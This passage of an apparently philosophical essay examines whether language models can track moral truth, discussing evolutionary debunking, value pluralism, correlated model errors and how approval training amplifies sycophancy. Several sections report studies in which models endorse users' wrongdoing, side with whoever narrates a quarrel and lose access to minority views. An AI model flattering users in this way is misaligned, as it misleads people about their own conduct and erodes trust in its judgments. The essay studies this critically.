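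This disappoints a realist who hoped that prediction had led models to a special property of wrongness, but it doesn't refute realism. Some psychologists think people also judge morals and manners with one general capacity, and such a capacity could still give true moral answers.

### Does the truth in ethics form a system?

A more optimistic view is that prediction can favor truth over error. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in a 2024 interview that there is a "relatively simple web of truth out there in the world", and that lies don't fit into it. If so, a model that compresses a vast amount of text might represent the truth more easily than a mass of unrelated errors. It could then fill gaps in the text and correct even widespread mistakes. If this worked for ethics, moral realists could explain how a model's moral views might be more accurate than the opinions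 it learned from.

Queloz argues that the idea depends on truth being systematic, meaning that truths are consistent with one another and connected, so that some can be inferred from others. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single X, and you are given a list of facts about its position, such as that it is not in the first row, not in the third row, not in the second column and not on a diagonal. If one fact is missing, you can often work it out from the rest. Systematic truth also helps to expose errors. For example, a detective can see through colluding witnesses because their story eventually conflicts with an established fact.

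The training objective doesn't include coherence. Queloz allows that models may learn to use it anyway, because a coherent continuation is more likely to match the actual text. But he thinks pretraining alone produces only a rudimentary sensitivity to coherence, mostly within a sentence or paragraph.

His main doubt is about ethics itself. Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams held that there are many distinct values, some of which inevitably conflict, and that no common scale or general rule settles the conflicts. For example, you may have to choose between being honest with a friend and being kind to her. Unlike conflicting beliefs about geography, at least one of which must be false, honesty and kindness may both still have a real claim on you when they conflict, and people often regret whatever they had to give up.

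If pluralism is right, a model can't treat a conflict between two moral claims as a sign that one is wrong, and it can infer less about missing moral truths from the ones it has. Queloz concludes that, to the extent pluralism is right, it will be harder for models to get beyond their training text in ethics than in geography. He doesn't conclude that there are no moral truths, and he notes that some pluralists are realists.

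One response is to reject pluralism. Utilitarians think a single value settles every apparent conflict, and Kantians think real moral obligations never conflict. But then the hope for models depends on one side being right in a very old dispute.

Another response is that human verdicts only have to be regular for models to predict them, and the results on American norms suggest that they are. Queloz can accept this, since he grants that a model could learn to predict what people consider relevant to a decision. The response doesn't help the realist either, because it concerns people's opinions rather than moral facts.

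The strongest reply is that pluralism leaves a good deal of structure. "Honesty counts in favor of telling her" and "kindness counts against it" can both be true, and both carry over to new cases. Pluralists can also accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Someone who thinks it is wrong to torment a dog but fine to torment a pig therefore has to find a relevant difference between the two cases, and may discover that there isn't one. People have often corrected their moral views by this kind of argument, and it needs no common scale of value. Queloz himself accepts that science may be a patchwork of locally coherent models, and local coherence may be enough for some progress in ethics too.

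There is slight evidence that models use such structure. Reblitz-Richardson also built probes for dilemmas in which two moral concerns conflict, such as a nurse breaking the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction for a dilemma overlapped 2.7 times as much with the directions for its own two concerns as with those for mismatched concerns, though most of the dilemma's direction was specific to the conflict. But the probes learned only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they don't show how a model would weigh one concern against the other.

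If this reply is right, a model could be better than the people who wrote its training text at noticing what counts for or against an unfamiliar act, and at spotting cases where they treated similar acts differently. It would get much less help with weighing these considerations, which is often what people are unsure about.

A model also can't use coherence to check whether the values it started from are right. A slave-owning society can have a fairly coherent defense of slavery, and in a model trained on its writings, the few abolitionists' views might be the ones that don't fit. When several accounts of the facts are equally coherent, Queloz suggests giving extra weight to authoritative sources. Developers could use survey maps for geography, but for ethics they would have to rely on their own moral views to decide which writers were authorities.

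## Moral views inherited at second hand from human writers

If there are stance-independent moral facts, a pretrained model can reflect them only to the extent that people's writing does. Their influence would have to pass along a chain:

moral facts → people's moral beliefs → what people write → the model's judgments

Errors can enter at every step when a model learns morality from human writing. People may be wrong about morality, and Street argues that realists should expect them to be. They don't always write what they believe, and some write far more than others. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that training mainly on English text skews models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The model then learns the text imperfectly.

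### A limit on what a model can learn from text

Suppose Nadia missed a football match and read the score in a newspaper. If you know what the newspaper printed, you can predict what Nadia believes, and finding out the actual score won't improve your prediction. Philosophers say the report screens off the score from her belief. Pretraining has the same structure, because its objective compares the model's predictions only with the text. Given what people wrote, moral truth makes no further difference to what the model learns.

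This doesn't by itself discredit the model. Nadia knows the score if the newspaper is reliable, and a model could likewise be right about cruelty because the writers were. But she can't get more out of the newspaper than it contains. A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this exact. Let M be the moral truth about some question, T the training text and J the model's judgment. If M can affect J only through T, then

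I(M; J) ≤ I(M; T)

Here I(M; J) is the mutual information between M and J, or how much learning J would reduce your uncertainty about M. However a model processes the text, its judgments can't contain more information about moral truth than the text does.

As with the likelihood ratio, the probabilities here measure how confident someone should be. The theorem assumes that this person has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. Nobody has, so we can use a computer to learn a digit of pi that no one ever wrote down. If reasoning can reach moral truths in the same way, we might learn something new about morality from a model.

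A simple calculation shows how the losses add up. Suppose writers are right about a certain kind of yes-or-no moral question 70% of the time, and the model copies a writer's verdict 95% of the time, whether or not the verdict is right. The model gets the right answer by copying a correct verdict or by miscopying a wrong one:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68

So the model is right about 68% of the time. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that larger models match people's moral and political values more closely, but even a model that copied the writers perfectly would be right only 70% of the time. If the writers do no better than chance, neither does the model. If prejudice leaves the writers right only 30% of the time, the model is right 32% of the time, and only because it sometimes miscopies them.

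### What pooling many writers adds

The inequality applies to the text as a whole, so a model can still be right more often than any single writer. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 98% of the time, because 51 or more are very unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

A model could benefit from this. If it gives answers in the proportions it found in the text, it repeats the verdict of a randomly chosen writer and is right 60% of the time. But if a user takes the model's most probable answer, the user in effect gets the result of a vote among the writers.

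The calculation depends heavily on the judges being independent. If all 101 judges got their opinion from the same sermon, and the sermon had a 60% chance of being right, they are either all right or all wrong, so the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each judge.

An evolved bias common to all writers falls between these cases. Suppose that a fifth of moral questions are about animals, and that a shared bias leaves each writer right on only 20% of these, compared with 70% of the rest. Each writer is then right 60% of the time overall. If their errors are otherwise independent, a majority of 101 writers will be wrong about nearly all the questions about animals and right about nearly all the others. Pooling their views therefore raises overall accuracy to about 80% but lowers accuracy on animals from 20% to almost zero, because it removes the errors that vary from writer to writer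 and makes the shared ones almost certain.

The same applies to agreement among models. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, suggests that if differently built AI systems converged on an answer to a philosophical question, this would be evidence that they were tracking the truth. It would be, if their errors were independent enough. On questions whose answers researchers can check, they often aren't:

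- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events that later did or didn't happen. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model managed 90.5%.
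- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looked at rough numerical estimates. Averaging 15 models with independent biases should have shrunk the bias by a factor of nearly four, but on two of the data sets it hardly shrank at all.

Training on much the same text would explain these results, but so would similar approval training, similar architectures or questions that mislead everyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, so greater accuracy may not make models more independent. Nobody has an answer key for moral questions, so researchers can measure how often models agree about ethics but not how often they share a mistake. If ten models give the same answer to a moral question about animals, that may be little more evidence than one model's answer.

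### Learning from a debunked witness

The evolutionary argument may still apply to language models' moral beliefs, even though natural selection didn't shape the models, because they learned those beliefs from human testimony. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, imagines cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great in any way, so they can't simply resume their argument.

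A journalist who has not been brainwashed then interviews the members, who seem honest and well informed. She takes accurate notes and comes to believe that the leader is great. She has done nothing wrong, but once she hears about the brainwashing, she has no more reason to believe he is great than they do. Her notes are good evidence only of what the members think.

A model trained on human writing is in much the same position. Even if its training taught it perfectly what people think, an argument that undermines the writers' moral beliefs also undermines the beliefs it learned from them. The variety of opinion in the text doesn't prevent this. Kantians and utilitarians disagree about a great deal, as the cult members did, but a common influence could still explain what they agree on.

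The journalist may reasonably go on believing in the leader if she never hears about the brainwashing, but readers who know about it should not treat her belief as evidence about the leader. Similarly, a user who accepts Street's argument against realism should stop treating a model's moral judgments as evidence of stance-independent truth, whatever the model has learned about evolution.

Testimony can also pass on knowledge, as when a model repeats that burns hurt people. This matters for the realist reply that we know pain is bad simply by feeling it. Kahane doubts that introspection can establish this. We may learn from it that we are in pain and what the pain is like, but not that the pain is objectively bad. But if people do know this by feeling pain, models can learn it from human writing even if they feel nothing. Bentham's Bulldog expects models to pick up many human intuitions from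 their training data, and notes that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad.

### Arguments and reforms in the text

The calculations above treated the training text as a collection of moral verdicts, but it also contains abolitionist pamphlets, dissenting court opinions and letters in which people explain why they changed their minds. Natural selection may have given these writers the feelings they started from, but it didn't produce their arguments. Street's point about contaminated tools applies to those arguments too, though less strongly if evolution is only one of several influences on what people value.

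A model can combine what different writers knew. One writer might report evidence that fish feel pain, and another might argue that pain matters whoever feels it, though neither considered how people treat fish. A model that put the two together would reach a conclusion that neither writer had reached. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because both premises were in the text.

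Some evidence suggests that pretrained models contain more moral information than their ordinary answers reveal. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used an algorithm that searches, without human labels, for the most coherent set of moral labels a model can give. On two sets of moral questions, these labels were more accurate than the answers of every pretrained model and chatbot they used for comparison. Models they trained on these labels did at least as well as models trained on human labels. They measured accuracy against the verdicts that people gave when other researchers built the tests. The result therefore suggests that coherence can help to recover what people think from a noisy record, but it can't show that the model corrected an error that people share.

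### Local debunking arguments

The text also includes evidence about where particular moral views came from. A global debunking argument, such as Street's, targets all moral beliefs at once, while a local one targets only a few. A model might use local arguments to work out which of its inherited views deserve the least trust.

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene describes a way to detect rationalization. In his example, your friend Alice goes on many dates and explains her verdicts by talking about wit, kindness and self-absorption. Then you notice that she has liked every man who is at least six foot four and nobody shorter. You can suspect that her reasons are rationalizations without examining each one, because you have found a factor that predicts her judgments and has no plausible connection with the reasons she gives. A model that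 has learned to predict millions of human verdicts might be very good at finding such factors.

Greene applies the debunking argument to retribution, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when punishing them does no good. He describes a study in which people considered fining a company whose flu vaccine had killed a child. In one version, the fine would lead the company to make a safer vaccine. In the other, it would lead the company to stop making the vaccine, even though the vaccine did more good than harm and no other firm could produce it. Most people said the fine should be the same in both cases. In other studies, people's outrage at an offense predicted how severely they wanted to punish it.

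On Greene's account, punishing cheats helped our ancestors by keeping cooperation stable. But selection gave them a taste for punishment rather than an ability to calculate its benefits, just as it made them enjoy food rather than understand nutrition. People therefore want to punish even when nothing good will come of it. Greene thinks it would be a strange coincidence if this taste matched an independent truth about what wrongdoers deserve. His broader theory links such judgments to emotion, and judgments about consequences to controlled reasoning. Dale and Gawronski write in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists reject this theory on empirical grounds. The argument about retribution depends on the evolutionary account of punishment but not on most of the broader theory.

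In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet challenges the belief that human interests count for more than similar interests of other animals. Jaquet attributes this belief largely to tribalism, an evolved tendency to favor one's own group. In one experiment, British participants matched animal words with French names more often than with English ones, as if animals and foreigners were both outsiders. Jaquet argues that tribalism is a bad guide to morality because it evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth and because it also produces racism.

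This argument is an undercutting defeater, so it can't show that animals matter as much as people do. But Jaquet points out that removing one intuition can settle a conflict among several. Many people also think that merely biological traits such as skin color don't affect how much someone matters, and that we shouldn't treat peaceful, intelligent aliens as we treat animals. If we can no longer rely on the intuition that humans come first, these other intuitions favor the animals.

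Jaquet's *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* also traces speciesist beliefs to the discomfort of people who eat meat but think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily. They can reduce this discomfort by deciding that animals don't matter much. A language model has no appetite for meat and belongs to no tribe, but it can still inherit the beliefs that these influences produced in the people whose writing it learned from.

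Partiality is a harder case. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that evolution explains why people favor themselves and their families. They think the principle that everyone's good counts equally comes from reason instead, so debunking undermines partiality but not impartiality. Kahane objects that this principle gives no guidance until we know what is good for people. He adds that evolution explains our belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains our love for our children. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. If our strong conviction that pain is bad is enough to defend that belief, parents can defend their partiality in the same way. Crisp (2025), in an article with the same title as the 2012 paper, agrees that this defense is available for partiality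 to kin, and suspects that most rational people would reject extreme impartiality.

### Choosing which views to discount

A model correcting its inherited moral views would need a standard for deciding which ones to discount. Discounting every view that evolution explains would go too far, because it would remove the belief that suffering is bad, which is the best reason to object to factory farming or pointless punishment. Discounting views that depend on morally irrelevant factors is better, but deciding which factors are irrelevant requires a moral judgment. For example, Greene thinks a child's distance from us is irrelevant to whether we should save it, but someone who believes in special duties to neighbors will disagree.

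Developers also can't rely on imitation to teach a model how to respond to evolutionary debunking arguments. Dale and Saad note that experts disagree about the right response, so there is no uncontroversial set of examples for the model to copy. If developers taught it to accept some debunking arguments against particular moral beliefs, it might extend them too far. For example, a model that learned to reject speciesism because it has tribal origins might also abandon warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

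A more promising standard is how well a process performs where we can check its results. Jaquet cites a study in which applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more invitations to interviews than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. Another found that basketball referees were more inclined to call fouls on players of a different race. If favoring one's own group distorts judgments about résumés and fouls, we have some reason to think it also distorts judgments about who matters morally. We can see the distortion in hiring and refereeing without assuming any moral view. Bentham's Bulldog describes a similar plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several AI systems with different rules of reasoning, see which did best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that one the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this might fail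 if getting ethics right depends on starting with the right intuitions.

Parents show why a factual track record isn't enough. They tend to overrate their own children's talents, so parental love is a poor guide to who should win a piano competition, but that doesn't mean parents have no special duties to their children. A model therefore also needs to consider whether people would stand by a judgment once they knew what had caused it. Greene describes an experiment in which people could share money with an anonymous stranger who had lost theirs. They gave 60% more on average if they had already drawn the stranger's number than if they were about to draw it. Few of them would defend that difference, whereas most parents would defend their special concern for their children even after learning about kin selection.

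Using both tests, a model could reasonably discount racial prejudice, which distorts factual judgments and which most people disown on reflection. It would keep the view that pain is bad, and probably much of our partiality toward family. Speciesism and retribution would be harder to settle, because many people still endorse them after hearing where they may have come from. The second test also relies on people's considered moral judgments, so it can't expose a bias that everyone shares and would endorse on reflection. If evolution left us with such a bias, a model that learned only from our writing would probably endorse it too.

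## Human approval as a selection pressure

Before releasing a chatbot, developers also train it on people's choices between answers. These raters may share the evolved biases of the people who wrote the training text, so their choices can pass on the same mistakes. Their choices can also introduce a new mistake, because people tend to like answers that take their side.

### From choices to rewards

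Suppose a user says she read her sister's diary because she was worried about her, and asks whether that was wrong. The model writes two answers. One says she acted out of love and did nothing wrong, and the other says she should apologize. A rater picks the answer they prefer.

Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. They usually relate the scores to the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

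P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula's probabilities depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores, and equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41.

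The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this step:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the optimization, which is greater when the penalty is weaker. In the diary example, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 1.5^β. If the model started out giving the two answers equally often, it will give the flattering one 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. Approval training can therefore make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority prefers, whereas training on prediction would have stopped at 60%, because it rewards a model for matching proportions.

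The formula has no term for whether reading the diary was wrong, so the truth can affect the result only through the raters. Suppose they prefer the reassuring answer 80% of the time when the user acted well and 60% of the time when she acted badly. A rater's preference for reassurance is then weak evidence that she acted well, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. After optimization at β = 5, the model reassures 99.9% of users who acted well and 88% of those who acted badly. The ratio falls to 1.13, so the model's reassurance is weaker evidence than a single rater's preference. The model's criticism is much stronger evidence that a user acted badly than a rater's preference for criticism, because the model almost never criticizes users who acted well. However, it criticizes only 12% of those who acted badly.

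Optimization amplifies whatever preference the raters have, so if they even slightly prefer the honest answer when the user acted badly, optimization makes that answer more likely. At β = 5, a 40% preference for reassurance in those cases shrinks to 12%.

Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction on factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. Anyone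 could have looked up the answers to these questions, and there is little reason to expect reward models to do better on questions like the one about the diary.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. Developers can find out which users are wrong about factual questions, but on moral questions they would have to judge by their own moral views, so the correction would only be as good as those views.

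### Flattery in moral and personal advice

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly tested whether a model would echo a user's opinion or give up a correct answer under pressure. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the leading models now show almost no sycophancy on such tests. But they still flatter people in subtler ways, such as accepting a one-sided account of a quarrel.

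*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on advice. It found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, all chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In another test, users described harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of these. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and Reddit's verdicts reflect its users' norms.

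Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants across the experiments still rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in two experiments they also trusted the flattering model's integrity more. If developers train on ratings like these, they will reward the answers that made people's moral judgment worse.

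People's explanations of their choices suggest that they can tell pleasant advice from useful advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, then chose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic model. They often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

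A test in the benchmark *ELEPHANT* (2025) is especially relevant to debunking because it doesn't need an answer key. Researchers take a conflict in which Reddit users sided with the author, retell it from the other person's point of view, and ask a model to judge both versions. According to *When the market asks no price*, models sided with both parties in 48% of the conflicts. Not all of these verdicts are mistakes, since some quarrels are nobody's fault and a retelling may make someone's behavior sound more reasonable than it was. But who was at fault doesn't depend on who describes the quarrel, so if a model's verdict does, something other than the moral facts is determining it.

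The same problem can appear when a model knows more about the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on claims that called for some correction or pushback. When they put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points.

### How much of this comes from approval?

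Many researchers have blamed approval training for sycophancy, usually without testing models at earlier stages. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Developers usually do instruction tuning between pretraining and approval training, teaching the model to imitate good answers in sample conversations. On ELEPHANT's measures of flattery in advice, the models scored 41% to 53% after pretraining, 75% to 84% after instruction tuning, and 74% to 88% after approval training. Across three benchmarks and three models, approval training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

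This is good evidence that approval training wasn't the main direct cause in these models. But Yang and colleagues point out that larger models that had already been through approval training wrote much of the instruction-tuning text. The small models may therefore have picked up raters' tastes indirectly, by imitating that text. The researchers also found that the answers raters chose were more sycophantic on average than the ones they rejected, as measured by a direction in the models' activations. Instruction tuning has the same objective as pretraining, applied to conversations that developers selected, so the two pressures overlap in practice.

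A good adviser agrees with people who are right, so agreement isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took this into account when they examined three large collections of human choices. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The overall difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes from visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values.

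The collections differed much more when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Chatbot Arena raters then favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3. The comparison can't isolate the effect of who was rating, because the groups saw different examples and had different instructions, but it does show that raters don't always strongly prefer moral flattery.

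A model can learn the wrong thing even from reasonable preferences. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, and the model may learn that agreement itself earns a reward. Raters may also be rewarding tone. *ELEPHANT* examined 1,404 requests for personal advice and found more emotional validation and indirect language in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, but no difference in how often the two accepted the user's framing.

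### Rewarding good arguments

Besides rewarding a model for the verdicts people prefer, developers could reward it for arguing well, which might also teach it to judge well. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, from Google DeepMind, tested this idea by having a model judge a tournament of its own moral arguments.

The researchers extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. They used a logic program to check that each was a real conflict, in which a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small Gemma model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of answers in both orders, so that an answer couldn't win just by coming first. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, the model chose the one people preferred in 78.5% of the pairs where its choice didn't depend on the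 order, so its judgments were a fair substitute for human approval.

The researchers then compared the model's moral judgment before and after this training, using tests it had not trained on:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous case when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
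| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but no better at resisting the narrator's version of events. It also used "must" and "should" far more often. One explanation in the paper is that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one from whatever premises are easiest to find, such as those the user has supplied. The researchers haven't tested this. They also trained only one size of model, once for each version of the method, so the small changes in the last two rows could differ in another run.

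The result matters because researchers often use consistency to assess moral judgment when they have no answer key. Good judgment requires consistency, since a verdict shouldn't depend on which option comes first. But training can remove that dependence without making the verdicts more accurate.

Raters might also reward a model for sounding principled. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposed its hypothesis of "moral ventriloquism" after studying how 13 models responded to six well-known dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug for a dying spouse. Other AI models assigned each of the more than 600 answers to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People in the lowest stages try to avoid punishment or serve their own interests. Those in the fourth appeal to law and social order, and those in the highest two appeal to abstract principles such as human dignity.

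The models' answers fell into the highest two stages 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for people. Only 10% were at the fourth stage, where about half of people are. Even the smallest model averaged above stage five, and asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. The mismatches between words and actions were largest in some mid-sized models, which argued in the language of the highest stages but chose actions more typical of the third or fourth.

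The paper attributes this pattern to approval training, but its evidence is indirect. It didn't test any models that had only been pretrained, so the elevated language might have come from moral philosophy in the training text. The AI judges had probably also learned to rate such language highly, and the paper acknowledges that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what approval training rewards. Reasoning from principle in every dilemma, as a committed Kantian would, is also not a fault. The mismatches between justification and action are better evidence for the hypothesis, but they appeared in only some of the models.

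### Losing the other side of an argument

A pretrained model can represent minority views because it was trained to predict what dissenters wrote. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied what happens to this ability when later training favors one side. They used everyday decisions on which people from different cultures reasonably disagree, such as whether to put family or personal choice first. The decisions involved six cultural values, and for each value they trained one copy of a model toward each side. They trained models from three families to imitate chosen answers, and also used a form of approval training for two of those families.

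When trained by imitation, the models soon chose the favored side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also largely lost the ability to pick the other side's answer when told to. In most of these cases they could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the other view, so they weren't just refusing. The researchers then briefly trained one model to match answers to views. Its ability to recognize the opposing view's answer and its ability to choose that answer when told to both rose from near zero to over 90%. The original training had probably made this knowledge hard to use without erasing it.

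These experiments were deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of real models mix many goals. Imitation narrowed the models as approval training did, so the cause seems to be one-sided training in general. Approval training, however, can produce a one-sided result even from a mixed signal. Dierking and colleagues point out that even a slight majority among raters produces a gap in reward, and strong optimization can then make the majority view dominant. If the majority is wrong about a moral question, a model might lose easy access to the view that would correct the error.

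Dierking and colleagues suggest that developers choose how often each perspective should appear on contested questions and penalize the model for straying too far from that mix. In theory, a perspective included in the target mix never disappears completely, however strong the optimization. In early experiments, the method moved models closer to their targets. This could keep a minority view available, but even the right proportions wouldn't establish which side of a debate is correct.

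### When each pressure does more damage

A debunker can use either selection pressure, prediction or human approval, to defend the premise that training would have favored the same moral judgments whatever the moral facts were. The realist's best reply about prediction is that some writers noticed moral truths and the model learned from those writers. The same reply about approval also requires that raters recognize those truths when they choose between two answers, and that they prefer answers that express them.

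People are less likely to do this when the truth is unwelcome. They also choose quickly. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) summarizes psychological research finding that immediate judgments rely on obvious cues such as fluency, whereas judgments after reflection can take consequences into account. The woman who read the diary might prefer reassurance today but, after a week of silence from her sister, wish the model had told her to apologize. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a standard that would count her later view, which it calls "reflective endorsement". Ordinary approval training records only her first reaction. That would be a problem even if moral truth were whatever people would approve of under ideal conditions, because a quick choice between two answers doesn't meet those conditions.

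The debunking argument from approval is therefore stronger for judgments about the user's own conduct. It rests on a specific influence, users' wish to hear that they are in the right, which has nothing to do with whether they are. Researchers can also test for this influence by changing who narrates a conflict. To debunk moral concepts learned from predicting text, one has to argue that the writers' moral beliefs did not track moral truth, which is a much larger claim.

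One great advantage of approval is that developers can choose the raters. They can filter the training text, but they can't ask writers who have died to reconsider their views. Suppose that 95% of what people wrote about a harmless practice condemns it, and a pretrained model does so equally often. Developers then recruit raters who know the practice well, and 60% of them prefer the tolerant answer. At β = 10, the same amplification that made flattery almost universal in the diary case raises the tolerant answer from 5% to 75%. Developers can also give raters relevant facts, ask for their reasons, and have people with no stake in a quarrel judge the answers about it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models favor agreement more when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

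Another option is to replace approval with written principles. A principle such as "do not take the user's side without considering the other person" counters the usual bias toward the user. But the wording matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model using grading instructions based on some of these values. Instructions that emphasized a value produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played it down. The effect was modest, and values they chose at random had effects in both directions. Well-worded principles can remove the pull of flattery, but not the moral mistakes of the people who wrote them.

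Training on human approval is likely to distort a model's moral concepts more than training on prediction when raters have a personal stake in the answer, they judge it quickly, and the model is strongly optimized for their approval. The first two conditions often hold when people rate advice about their own quarrels. Approval can also be the more distorting of the two on questions that divide people, because a small majority of raters may outweigh a minority that happens to be right.

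Training a model to predict text is a greater danger than training it on human approval when nearly all writers share a mistake and the victims have left little writing of their own. The treatment of fish may be an example. Ordinary raters won't help much, because they probably share the mistake and will make the model more confident in it. Raters who know more about what fish can feel might correct it, if developers recruit them.

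## Third-factor explanations and whether they apply to trained systems

Recruiting better raters does not answer a debunker who doubts everyone's moral beliefs, because the new raters' beliefs have the same evolutionary history as everyone else's. Some realists concede to this debunker that moral facts had no influence on evolution, and they deny, as realists must, that anyone's beliefs determine the moral facts. They argue that our beliefs match the facts anyway, because a third factor explains both.

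Third-factor explanations are common outside ethics. Bhogal's *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?* describes a friend who says she intends to go to a concert tomorrow evening. The next evening, you believe she is there, and she is. Neither your belief nor her presence caused the other, but her intention explains both, so the match is no coincidence. A realist who found a similar link between moral facts and moral beliefs could accept the whole evolutionary explanation of those beliefs. If the link extended to training, a model's moral judgments might match the moral facts even though nobody had checked them.

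### Survival, rights and pleasure

Enoch (2010) argues in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* that the hardest task for realists is to explain why our beliefs about values and reasons correlate with independent truths about them. He proposes a "pre-established harmony", a phrase from Leibniz, who thought that mind and body never affect each other but agree because God set them up to do so. Enoch does not appeal to God, and instead assumes that survival, or whatever else selection "aimed" at, is at least somewhat good.

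Feeding children, for example, helps them survive, so selection favored parents who believed that feeding their children was good and acted accordingly. Given the moral premise that survival is good, the same fact also explains why the belief is true. Korman and Locke show how a realist could then argue that the belief is safe, because feeding children could not easily have failed to help them, and parents could not easily have failed to approve of it.

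Enoch's premise is easy to accept because it is modest, but that also limits what it can support. Selection favored survival only as a means to reproduction, and a male lion that kills another male's cubs has more offspring without doing anything good. Many moral questions also have little to do with survival. Enoch needs only a rough initial match between moral beliefs and moral truths, which reflection could then improve, but Carlsmith doubts that it would. Suppose the instruction in the envelope is to maximize oxygen. Helium is a remarkably close guess, given everything the instruction might have been, but no amount of reflection will take Rosie, his robot with the helium intuitions, from helium to oxygen.

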